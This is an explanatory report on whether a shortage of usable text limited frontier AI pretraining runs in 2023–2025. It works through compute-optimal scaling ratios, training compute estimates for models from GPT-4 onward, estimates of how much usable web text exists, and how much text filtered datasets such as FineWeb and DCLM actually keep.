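# Did scarce text limit the size of AI pretraining runs in 2023–2025?

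## What would it mean for data to limit the size of a training run?

A large language model is a program that its developers train in stages. In the first and usually largest stage, pretraining, it learns to predict each next piece of text in an enormous collection. Until 2022, the companies that build the leading models, usually called labs, rapidly increased the size of their pretraining runs. Each numbered generation of OpenAI's GPT series took roughly a hundred times as much computation as the one before. OpenAI pretrained GPT-4 in 2022, and for about three years afterwards most leading models came from runs that were not much larger. A common explanation is that the labs were running out of text.

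### Tokens, parameters and loss

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English token is about 0.8 words, according to *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; revised 2024), a study from the research group Epoch AI. Training sets run to trillions of tokens, and 10T means ten trillion.

A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that training adjusts. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes. A simple approximation gives this total:

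C ≈ 6 × N × D

A training run takes C ≈ 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes. For each token, the model uses each parameter about once to make its prediction, which takes one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token. DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and processed 1.4 trillion tokens, so its run took about 6×10^23 FLOP. D includes repeated tokens, so a lab that goes through the same text twice (two epochs) doubles D without finding any more text.

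Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not trained on. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a loss of about 2.1 and a perplexity of 8. Some researchers report perplexity instead of loss, and Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats the two as equivalent. Loss is useful here because it isolates pretraining. It does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

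### Why larger runs need more text

A lab with a fixed number of FLOP can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on a lot. Before 2022, labs mostly chose large models. GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion parameters) and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG all trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. This followed a 2020 recommendation from OpenAI researchers that a lab with ten times the FLOP should train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. On that advice, a run with a hundred times the FLOP would need little more than three times the text, so the supply of text would have been a minor concern.

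Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned the advice. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and looked for the split between parameters and tokens that gave the lowest loss for a given number of FLOP. This split is called compute-optimal. They estimated it in three ways, and one was to fit a formula to all the final losses:

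L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and it shrinks as parameters increase. B/D^β is the extra loss from processing a finite amount of text. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to their runs.

With C fixed at 6ND, a model with one per cent more parameters must train on about one per cent fewer tokens. At the best split, the reduction in loss from the extra parameters equals the increase from the missing tokens, so αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Solving this shows that D grows as C^(α/(α+β)) and N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). The fitted α and β are close to each other, so both exponents are near one half, and the number of tokens needed grows roughly with the square root of computation. A run with a hundred times the FLOP should therefore have about ten times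 the parameters and ten times the tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the result by training Chinchilla with the same FLOP as Gopher, a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, against Gopher's 60.0.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the rule of thumb, though the original formula did not support it. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from a published figure and found that the formula's fitted constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, because the fitting software had stopped too early. Their own fit (α = 0.348, β = 0.366) gives about 20, in line with the other two methods. For runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, however, the data are consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. At a fixed number of FLOP, the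 tokens needed vary with the square root of that ratio, so the top of the range requires about three times as much text as the bottom.

The optimal ratio of tokens to parameters should barely change as runs grow. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives this from the near-equality of α and β. With the corrected constants, the optimal ratio for a run a hundred times larger would be only about 11 per cent lower.

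### The pause after GPT-4

Labs rarely publish the size of their runs, so most of the figures are estimates. Epoch AI uses a reported number where one exists. Otherwise it either counts operations, much as in the formula above, or works from the chips and the length of the run. For GPT-4, the evidence is leaked hardware data, which suggest that about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips ran for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. At full speed, those chips would have done about 6×10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1×10^25 is about a third of that, which is plausible because chips spend much of their time waiting for data to reach them.

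The table gives estimates for some of the best-known models that followed, from Epoch AI.

| Model | Developer | Released | Estimated FLOP | Relative to GPT-4 | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 1 | low precision |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | March 2024 | 1.6×10^25 | 0.8 | low precision |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | 3.8×10^25 | 1.8 | low precision |
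| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8×10^25 | 1.8 | high precision |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6×10^26 | 22 | high precision |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 6.4×10^25 | 3.0 | low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 1.5×10^26 | 7 | speculative |

Some of these numbers are uncertain. Where a lab disclosed too little, Epoch AI inferred the FLOP from benchmark scores. That method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when its researchers tested it on models of known size. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since written that outside estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. The GPT-4.5 figure may be much too low. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts that model's training cost only slightly below Grok 4's, which was roughly $500 million, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an estimated 3.4×10^25 FLOP,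 cost a few tens of millions. The totals also include post-training, the stages after pretraining, but this hardly affects the figures for earlier models, because until about September 2024 labs typically used a hundred times more compute for pretraining.

Even so, there was a pause in scaling. According to the article on GPT-5, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its computation. The most compute-intensive models had been growing about fivefold a year, which would have meant more than a fiftyfold increase over the same period. A few runs did get much bigger, especially Grok-3, so whatever held the others back did not make a run twenty times GPT-4's size impossible.

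Loss also fell slowly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses OpenAI's measurements on a held-out sample of its own code. Loss (log-perplexity) fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and about seven times faster after that.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of the data explanation at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, when he said that pretraining as people knew it would end. He said computing power was growing but data was not, "because we have but one internet" (Dastin 2024, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*, Reuters). A year earlier he had called the data situation "still quite good", and according to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, most people in 2023 expected enough untapped data for at least one more generation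 after GPT-4. Between Sutskever's two statements, the press reported on Orion, the model OpenAI meant as GPT-4's successor. OpenAI researchers gave a lack of high-quality training data as one reason for its small gains, according to The Decoder. This would explain why a large run disappointed, but not why a lab would choose a small one.

### When is text a binding limit?

Text limited the size of a training run if the lab would have made the run larger with more text of the same quality. Scarcity alone does not show this, because most labs would always like more good text, just as they would like more chips and more time.

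Suppose a lab in 2023 had received another 20 trillion tokens, as good as the ones it already had, with no change to its chips, budget or deadlines. If it would then have trained a larger model, text was limiting the size of its run. If it would have gone ahead with the same run, something else determined the size, perhaps a shortage of chips or a cheaper way to improve the model. The extra tokens have to be as good as the old ones because the web always has more low-quality text, and a lab that turns that down may still be short of good text.

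Nobody can test directly whether a lab would have done a larger run if it had more text, and labs do not publish their deliberations, so the evidence has to come from what they did. One useful piece of evidence is the number of tokens they used per parameter. A lab that is short of text should end up below the compute-optimal ratio, because it has FLOP to spare but no new text to train on. Many labs did the reverse, which is called overtraining, and used far more tokens per parameter than is optimal, usually to get a small model that is cheap to run. A lab that uses 100 tokens per parameter could train a model five times larger on the same tokens, at five times the FLOP, and still have 20 per parameter, so its supply of text did not prevent a larger run.

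People who say that data held back pretraining may be making quite different claims. One is that there were too few tokens of any kind for a larger run. To test this, we can compare the number of tokens that existed with the number the run would need.

Saying that data limited a training run could also mean that there were plenty of tokens but too few good ones. This is harder to check because there is no accepted measure of quality. Villalobos and colleagues instead call one dataset better than another if training on it gives better performance at a similar size. Hoffmann and colleagues already guessed in 2022 that larger datasets would help only if the data was of high quality. The Orion reports concern this kind of limit.

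Another claim is that text would run out later. Sutskever's remark was about the future, though people often quote it to explain what had already happened. The forecasts also changed. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) cites the first version of the Epoch AI study as predicting that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. The revised version predicts that public text will run out between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. The dates differ partly because they refer to different text, and partly because researchers had found by 2024 that well-filtered web pages could beat curated collections. A shortage forecast for 2028 could not make a 2023 run smaller, except indirectly, if a lab responded early by moving money to methods that need less text.

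### A cost before a stop

A lab that runs short of text can keep its run the same size by training on the same text several times. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model of 8.7 billion parameters four times on 44 billion tokens, and its loss was only 0.5 per cent higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion. The lab can also loosen its filters and accept worse text, mix in more computer code, or use text written or rewritten by a model (synthetic data). In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues judged the evidence on synthetic text to be mixed. It worked best where a computer can check the output, as in mathematics and programming, but repeated training on a model's own output could make later text more uniform and less realistic.

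A lab short of text can also train a bigger model on the text it has, and the Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of how much improvement it would lose by doing so. A run of 500 billion parameters on 10T tokens uses 3×10^25 FLOP. With ten times the FLOP and ample text, the lab would make both the model and the text about 3.2 times larger. Using the corrected constants, the part of the loss above the floor E would fall from 0.078 to 0.052. With text stuck at 10T tokens, the lab would have to make the model ten times larger, and that part of the loss would fall to 0.055, so the lab would keep about 87 per cent of the gain. With a hundred times the FLOP on the same text, it would keep about three quarters.

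These numbers are only an illustration, because they extrapolate far beyond the models the formula was fitted to, which had at most 16 billion parameters. They also leave out the cost of running the model after training. A model ten times larger costs about ten times as much to run per token, which matters a good deal to a company that sells access to it. Still, the general pattern is probably right. A shortage of text first reduces the value of extra computation, and it limits the size of a run only when the reduction is large enough that the lab would rather use its chips for something else.

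## How much text does a run near 10^26 FLOP need?

GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 FLOP, so a lab that wanted a clear step up in 2023 or 2024 would have planned a run of around 10^26. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes C ≈ 6ND FLOP, so the number of tokens such a run needs depends on how many tokens the lab chooses to use per parameter.

### From FLOP to tokens

Let r be the number of tokens per parameter, so r = D/N. Then N = D/r, and C = 6ND becomes C = 6D²/r. Solving for D gives:

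D = √(rC/6)

A run of 10^26 FLOP at 40 tokens per parameter needs about 26 trillion tokens. Multiplying 10^26 by 40 gives 4×10^27, dividing by 6 gives 6.7×10^26, and the square root of that is 2.6×10^13. The model then has 26 trillion ÷ 40, or about 650 billion, parameters.

The amount of text a run needs therefore grows only with the square root of its compute. At the same ratio, a run five times as large as GPT-4's needs about 2.2 times as many tokens, and a lab that doubles its text can make its run four times larger. The number of tokens needed also grows with the square root of r, so a lab that assumes a ratio of 20 when the right one is 40 will underestimate the tokens it needs by about 30 per cent.

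Because D counts repeated text, a lab can reach it partly by training on the same text more than once, though each extra pass helps less than the one before (*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, 2026).

The table gives D, in trillions of tokens, for three sizes of run. The smallest is about the size of GPT-4's. The largest is roughly what a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about the size of the biggest in 2024, could do in three and a half months, according to Vladimir Nesov's LessWrong essay *Slowdown After 2028* (2025).

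| Size of run (FLOP) | r = 20 | r = 40 | r = 120 | r = 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×10^25 | 8T | 12T | 20T | 28T |
| 10^26 | 18T | 26T | 45T | 63T |
| 3×10^26 | 32T | 45T | 77T | 110T |

The ratios of 20 and 40 are for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The ratios of 120 and 240 are for sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

### Ratios for dense models

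The usual way to find the best ratio is to train models of several sizes with the same number of FLOP and plot final loss against size. The smallest models do badly because they have too few parameters, and the largest because they get through too little text before the FLOP run out. The best size is at the bottom of the curve. Researchers then repeat this with larger budgets to see how the best size changes.

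Hoffmann and colleagues did this for nine budgets, from 6×10^18 to 3×10^21 FLOP. The best number of parameters grew as C^0.49 and the best number of tokens as C^0.51, so the ratio between them hardly changed. They used another method, based on the lowest loss that any model reached at each number of FLOP, to project that a trillion-parameter model would be the best choice at 1.27×10^26 FLOP and would need 21.2T tokens. With r = 20, the formula above gives 20.6T for a run of that size.

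The figure of 20 tokens per parameter was partly a choice. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best model for Gopher's compute budget had between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They trained one with 70 billion, which gave 20 tokens per parameter, and cited the dataset as one reason for choosing the larger end. A model with 40 billion parameters would have had about 60 tokens per parameter. But the 40 billion estimate came from the formula whose fitting had stopped too early, and the corrected version agrees with 20.

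*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta repeated the exercise on its own data to choose the size of its largest Llama 3 model. Meta trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters using 6×10^18 to 10^22 FLOP, found the best model at each compute level, and fitted a power law to the number of tokens those models used. Extrapolating to the planned 3.8×10^25 FLOP gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55T tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter. Meta built the model with 405 billion parameters and trained it on 15.6T tokens.

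The published law, D = 0.29 × C^0.53, gives only about 10T tokens at 3.8×10^25 FLOP. The printed exponent is probably truncated, since an exponent of about 0.538 would give the 16.55T that Meta reported and used. The figures here start from 16.55T.

Because Meta's exponent is slightly above one half, the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises by about 15 per cent for every tenfold increase in compute. Meta's law gives about 28T tokens at 10^26 FLOP, where the table has 26T, and about 50T at 3×10^26, where it has 45T. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, the ratio falls slightly as compute grows. Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs in their largest runs that they might be overestimating the best model size at high compute budgets, which would support a rising ratio. Either way, the change is too small to matter much here.

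The difference in compute budget explains only part of the gap between Meta's 40 tokens per parameter and the 20 found by Hoffmann and colleagues. At Chinchilla's budget, Meta's law still gives about 30. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the text, the models or how the two groups trained them.

### Ratios for sparse models

In a sparse, or mixture-of-experts, model, many layers contain alternative blocks called experts. For each token, a small routing component selects a few experts and leaves the others idle. The parameters used for a given token are called active. Idle parameters add almost no arithmetic, so the size of the run is about 6 × active parameters × tokens. The formula for D still holds if r means tokens per active parameter.

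In the Apple study *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), Abnar, Shah and colleagues checked this approximation against a detailed count of operations and found that the two stayed close at every level of sparsity. To measure how sparsity changes the best use of a fixed compute budget, they trained models with five budgets between 3×10^19 and 10^21 FLOP, varied the share of idle experts from zero to 98 per cent, and looked for the best model size at each level of sparsity.

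At every budget, sparser models reached a lower loss. The best sparse model had more total parameters than the best dense one, but fewer active parameters. The extra parameters add capacity while using almost no extra FLOP. Having fewer active parameters reduces the FLOP needed per token, so the sparse model trains on more text with the same budget.

A sparse run that processes k times as many tokens as a dense run with the same FLOP must have k times fewer active parameters, so its ratio of tokens to active parameters is k² times as high. Nesov took the ratios from graphs in the Apple study. With one expert in eight active, the best ratio was about three times that of a dense model, and with one in 32 active, as in DeepSeek-V3, it was about six times. Sparse runs at these ratios process about 1.7 and 2.4 times as many tokens as a dense run with the same FLOP.

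To forecast when text would run out, Nesov then multiplied these factors by Meta's ratio of 40 to get 120 and 240. At a ratio of 240, a run of 4×10^27 FLOP in 2026 would use 400T tokens. The two right-hand columns of the table apply the same ratios to the smaller runs of 2023–2025.

### What a wrong ratio costs

Missing the best ratio of tokens to parameters raises the loss only slightly, because the loss curve is nearly flat around its lowest point. At 10^26 FLOP, the formula that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to the Chinchilla data gives a best split of about 16 trillion tokens and 1 trillion parameters, with a loss of 1.880. Training a model with twice the parameters on half as many tokens would take the same FLOP and raise the loss by about 0.002, or 0.1 per cent, which is about the same as losing 16 per cent of the compute. With a quarter of the tokens, the loss would be 0.008 higher,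 which is like losing half of the compute.

| Tokens, as a share of the best number | Parameters, relative to the best model | Extra loss at 10^26 FLOP | Equivalent loss of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 0.002 | 16 per cent |
| 1/4 | 4 | 0.008 | 49 per cent |

So the difference between 20 and 40 tokens per parameter hardly matters. If 40 is right and a lab uses 20, it wastes the equivalent of about 4 per cent of its compute. Meta's researchers also found in their experiments that small changes in the balance between model size and tokens had little effect, and less still as compute budgets grew. They concluded that such changes would not affect their largest model much.

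These calculations leave out the cost of running the model after training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. A lab that overtrains at 100 tokens per parameter would use 41T tokens in a run of 10^26 FLOP and get a model of about 400 billion parameters. That is more text than the lowest-loss run would need, but the lab could still do a run of the same size with less.

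### How the ratio depends on the text

Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which found that a lab with higher-quality data should use fewer tokens per parameter and put more of its compute into a larger model. The amount of text a run needs therefore depends on the text's quality. A lab that runs out of its best sources and turns to worse ones gets more tokens, but it may also need more of them. Nesov expects the best ratio of tokens to parameters to rise for this reason as datasets grow.

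That does not explain Meta's higher ratio very well. Meta filtered its web pages heavily, and its final mix was about 25 per cent mathematics and reasoning and 17 per cent computer code. These kinds of text may have a different best ratio from ordinary prose for reasons that have little to do with quality. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their analysis on web pages and on code, and both times found that tokens and parameters should grow in about equal proportion. So the square-root rule seems to hold across kinds of text, even though the ratio varies.

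Token counts from different labs are also not quite comparable, because the software that splits text into tokens varies. Llama 3's averages 3.94 characters of English per token, against 3.17 for Llama 2's. The same English text therefore takes about a fifth fewer tokens for Llama 3, so Meta's 16.55T tokens would have been more than 20T with Llama 2's software.

A dense model trained with 10^26 FLOP would need between 18T and 26T tokens, based on the two estimates of the best ratio, 20 and 40 tokens per parameter.

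### Why the sparse ratios are less reliable

The ratios of 120 and 240 depend on a much longer extrapolation. The largest runs in the Apple study used 10^21 FLOP, 100,000 times less than 10^26, whereas Meta extrapolated from 10^22 to 3.8×10^25, a factor of 3,800. Nesov also multiplied results from two different datasets, assuming that sparsity raises the best ratio by the same factor regardless of the text or the size of the run.

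Abnar and colleagues have some evidence against that last assumption. In their experiments, the best number of active parameters fell faster with sparsity at larger budgets, so the factors of three and six could be too low for large runs. However, the single formula they fitted to their results worked poorly outside the fitted data. It explained 99 per cent of the variation in loss among the models used for fitting, but only 68 per cent among the sparsest models, which they had held back as a test. Nesov's ratios don't depend on this formula, because they come from the curves for individual budgets.

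*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026), a newer study from Amazon, found an effect in the same direction in a separate set of sparse models with up to 2.7 billion active parameters. The best number of active parameters fell as sparsity rose at every budget tested.

At 10^26 FLOP, the Amazon formula gives a best ratio of about 5 tokens per active parameter when one parameter in eight is active, and about 12 when one in 32 is. These are roughly four and nine times what the formula gives for a dense model, a somewhat larger relative effect than Nesov's. But its ratio for a dense model is less than 2, which is hard to believe when experiments designed to measure that ratio gave 20 and 40. The data determined only two of the formula's eleven coefficients well, so the formula can fit small models accurately and still be badly wrong at a much larger scale.

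Practical limits on sparsity also reduce the demand for text. Sarkar and colleagues found that when they counted only FLOP, the best choice was always the sparsest model within the range of their experiments. But sparser models spend more of their time moving data between chips. They estimated that on a cluster of 512 chips, the sparsest design they compared would take 1.7 times as long per FLOP as the least sparse. When they fixed the cluster and the training time instead of the FLOP, a less sparse design was best. A lab that chooses its model this way would need less text than one that considers only FLOP.

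A lab can also train a dense model instead of a sparse one. With 30T tokens and 10^26 FLOP, it has too little text for a sparse model at 120 tokens per active parameter but enough for a dense one at 40. By choosing the dense model, the lab gives up some of the efficiency gain from sparsity. That could still discourage a larger run, but it is not a hard limit.

### Which runs fit into 15T to 40T tokens

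Developers who published their dataset sizes in this period mostly reported between 15T and 40T tokens. Of the twelve cells in the table, two are below this range, five are within it and five are above it.

At GPT-4's size, text was not scarce on any of these assumptions. A dense model needed 8T to 12T tokens, less than the smallest dataset in the range, and even a very sparse one needed only 28T. At 10^26 FLOP, dense models needed 18T to 26T, well within the range, but the sparse models needed 45T and 63T, more than the largest dataset in it. At 3×10^26 FLOP, only a dense model at the Chinchilla ratio stayed within the range, at 32T. The other cases needed 45T to 110T.

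Rearranging the formula gives the largest run that a dataset supports, C = 6D²/r. A lab with 40T tokens, each used once, could do a run of 4.8×10^26 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter, 2.4×10^26 at 40, 8×10^25 at 120, and 4×10^25 at 240. Even the smallest of these is twice the size of GPT-4's run. With 15T tokens, the limits are about a seventh as large, from 6.8×10^25 down to 5.6×10^24, so the sparse ratios matter a lot for a lab at the bottom of the range.

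These limits are soft because the loss curve is very flat. If the corrected Chinchilla formula is also a fair guide to sparse models, which nobody has tested at this scale, a lab with 40T tokens would effectively lose less than 1 per cent of its compute on a run for which 45T was optimal. The loss would be about 7 per cent if the optimum were 63T, 14 per cent if it were 77T, and 30 per cent if it were 110T. Thirty per cent is a substantial waste on a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the run would still be far better than one of 10^26 FLOP with the ideal amount of data.

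A lab with only 15T tokens would be worse off. At 10^26 FLOP, it would lose the equivalent of about 10 per cent of its compute if it trained a dense model at Meta's ratio, and about half if it trained a very sparse one. It would do better to choose a less sparse model, find more text or repeat the text it had.

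## How much usable text existed?

A run of 10^26 FLOP needed 18T to 26T tokens for a dense model and 45T to 63T for a sparse one. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the 2024 supply at about 300T tokens, which would have been more than enough, but their figure includes repeated training on the same text. They made a rough measurement of the web, reduced it for quality, and then multiplied the result to account for that repetition.

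### Measuring the web

Researchers started with the indexed web, meaning the pages that a search engine lists, and estimated the size of Google's index from word frequencies. They chose 100 words, from very common to rare, measured the share of pages containing each word in a clean collection of web pages, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The estimates varied a lot from word to word. The median was 250 billion pages, with a 95 per cent range of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

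The average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes per page ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440T tokens

The published estimate of 510T tokens is the median of many simulations in which Villalobos and colleagues gave each input a range instead of a single value. The 95 per cent range runs from 130T to 2,100T, and most of that spread comes from uncertainty about the number of pages.

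Some of the choices behind the estimate push it up. The result counts come from Google's search API, which reports about twice as many results as the ordinary search page. The page length, which works out to 1,750 tokens, also looks high, since documents in two big public datasets, RedPajama-V2 and DCLM, average about 1,100 and 1,200. At 1,200 tokens each, 250 billion pages would hold 300 trillion tokens.

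Common Crawl is a public archive that has saved snapshots of the web since 2007, and most open datasets come from it. It covers about 75 billion distinct addresses, and Villalobos and colleagues estimate that it holds 130T tokens (100T to 260T). To estimate the text on the whole web, including pages behind logins, they estimated how much text people uploaded in 2024 (180T to 500T tokens), scaled that figure to the number of internet users in every other year, and added up the years. The total was 3,100T (1,900T to 5,200T), which they treat as an upper bound on the indexed web.

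The gap between 130T and 510T mattered to the labs because anyone can download Common Crawl, but a lab must collect the rest of the indexed web with its own crawler, a program that visits and copies web pages. This takes a lot of money and engineering, but OpenAI and Anthropic both do it, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024).

### From 510T to 300T

Much of the web is spam, menus, lists of keywords and near-copies of other pages. Villalobos and colleagues judged that, after removing copies, a lab could use 10 to 40 per cent of web text without much harm to the model. They based this range on two experiments that trained small models on Common Crawl text. In one, the filters removed only about 30 per cent of the text. In the other, the best model was trained on about a tenth of the original.

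A usable share of 10 to 40 per cent would leave between 51T and 204T of the 510T. The geometric mean of the two percentages is 20 per cent, which would leave about 100T.

Villalobos and colleagues then allowed for training on the same text many times. Muennighoff and colleagues had estimated that this could increase effective data, the amount of fresh text that would give the same loss, by a factor of 3 to 15. Villalobos and colleagues lowered the top of that range to 5 because reaching 15 would take a very wasteful number of passes. Their summary of the paper gives the factor as 2 to 5. They estimated an effective stock of about 300T, with a 90 per cent range of 100T to 1,000T.

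Dividing the 300T by the repetition factor shows how much distinct text is behind it.

| Repetition factor | Distinct usable text | Share of the 300T that comes from repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150T | 50 per cent |
| 3 | 100T | 67 per cent |
| 5 | 60T | 80 per cent |

So at least half of the widely cited figure is repetition, and probably about two thirds. Without the repetition, the indexed web held roughly 100T tokens of usable text. The formula C = 6D²/r, where r is the number of tokens per parameter, gives the largest run this text could support if a lab used each token once. The limit would be 1.5×10^27 FLOP for a dense model at 40 tokens per parameter and 2.5×10^26 for a very sparse one at 240. With only 51T tokens, the limits would be 3.9×10^26 and 6.5×10^25. On these estimates, a dense run several times larger than 10^26 FLOP was possible without repeating any text. Only very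 sparse models could have run short, and only if the amount of usable text was near the low end of the range.

In 2024, the blog Educating Silicon separately estimated a similar total. It put all high-quality web text at 60T to 160T, and all public text that a lab might realistically gather, in every language, at 100T to 200T. It calls the reasoning behind its web figure extremely crude, so the agreement adds only a little confidence.

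### Why the forecast moved

The first version of the Epoch AI study, published in November 2022, projected that high-quality text would run out in about 2024. The median date was mid-2024 if training sets kept growing at past rates, and early 2024 if their growth was projected from the computation labs would be able to afford. Neither range extended past 2025.

The forecast depended on what counted as high quality. Villalobos and colleagues defined it as text that had passed some human check, such as peer review, editing or upvotes from readers. They found that three respected training sets were each about half scraped web text, with most of the rest made up of books, scientific papers, code and news. They then estimated the amount of text in digitised books, papers and public code, and assumed that these would make up 30 to 50 per cent of any high-quality dataset. That gave about 9 trillion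 words (4.6 to 17 trillion), or roughly 11 trillion tokens.

With this method, the scarcest types of text limited the size of the whole dataset. A lab could not add another 20T tokens of web pages, because books and papers would then make up too small a share of the mix. The same study estimated that at least 70 trillion words of ordinary text existed and would not run out until the 2030s or later.

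In one sense the forecast came true on time, because in 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 on 15.6T tokens, more than the estimated stock of high-quality text. Meta got that many tokens by filtering the web instead of keeping the old data mix.

Two findings changed the forecast. Carefully filtered web text worked well for training, which raised the estimate of good text from 10T to around 50T. Repeating text in training did little harm, adding another factor of 2 to 5. Together these give 100T to 250T, close to the newer method's estimate of 300T. The new forecast had the stock running out in 2028, with an 80 per cent range of 2026 to 2032.

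In April 2024 Stanford's AI Index, an annual report on the field, still repeated the old projection that the largest models could run out of text that year. The same week, Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, said he expected public data to last another five or six years (Quach, 2024, *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*). He explained that his team had become less sure that models needed to train only on high-quality text.

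In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) estimated only about a 20 per cent chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training runs by 2040. They expected researchers to use data more efficiently once it became scarce.

The newer dates also depend on how labs train. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI calculated that the stock would last until 2027 if labs overtrained their largest models fivefold, but only until 2025 if they overtrained them a hundredfold. Epoch AI's later report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* also counted images, video and repeated text, and estimated the equivalent of 400T to 20,000T tokens by 2030. In *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, however, Epoch AI considered it plausible that public text would run out before 2027.

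### What people got out of Common Crawl

All of these figures are estimates of text that nobody has gathered in one place. Several groups have published figures for the text they collected and cleaned, and these are much smaller.

In *RedPajama*, Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) processed 84 snapshots of Common Crawl, from 2014 to April 2023, and kept text in five European languages. The raw text came to 123.7T tokens. They scored each document by how well a simple statistical model trained on Wikipedia could predict it, and the worst-scoring group held 73.0T tokens. Dropping that group and removing exact duplicates left 30.4T tokens, of which 20.5T were English.

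Penedo and colleagues, at the AI company Hugging Face, built FineWeb from 96 snapshots. They kept only English pages, blocked adult sites and filtered out gibberish and repetitive text, which left 36T tokens. They then removed near-duplicates (pages at least 75 per cent similar to another page) within each snapshot separately, which left 20T. Further rules, such as one against pages where few lines end in punctuation, left 15T in the final dataset. FineWeb-Edu, a stricter selection of educational pages, has 1.3T.

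The strictest filters come from *DataComp-LM* (DCLM; Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which researchers compete to build better training sets. The paper extracted 240T tokens from all Common Crawl snapshots before 2023, and its recommended dataset contains 3.8T of them, or 1.6 per cent.

| Dataset | Raw text | After basic filters | After removing duplicates | Final size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
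| RedPajama-V2 | 123.7T, five languages | 50.7T | 30.4T | 30.4T |
| FineWeb | 96 snapshots | 36T, English only | 20T within snapshots, 4T across all of them | 15T |
| DCLM | 240T, all languages | 24T, English only | not published separately | 3.8T |

For *Olmo 3*, an open model from December 2025, basic rules and an English filter cut 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents to 38.7 billion, about 15 per cent. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC has 6.3T tokens, but *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that a model wrote 1.9T of them by rephrasing existing pages. New snapshots had expanded FineWeb to more than 18.5T tokens by September 2026, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). The dataset has grown by about 10 per cent a year, far more slowly than the training runs that might use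 it.

A small open dataset does not show that text was scarce. To save money, *Dolma* (2024) downloaded only as much of Common Crawl as it needed to reach its target of 2T to 3T tokens.

### What the filters throw away

DCLM's filters discard a lot of good text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied the filters one at a time to a random sample of DCLM's 240T tokens. The English filter alone kept only 28.2 per cent, so DCLM discards most of the text it rejects because it is in another language. A rule against repetitive pages kept 45.3 per cent, and the full set of basic rules kept 13 per cent.

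DCLM's final step uses a small classifier to score documents by how closely they resemble good explanations and instructions. Li and colleagues kept the top 10 per cent. They compared this cutoff with looser ones by training models of 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens each. The model trained on the top 10 per cent scored 29.2 on MMLU, against 27.2 for the top 15 per cent and 24.2 for the top 20 per cent.

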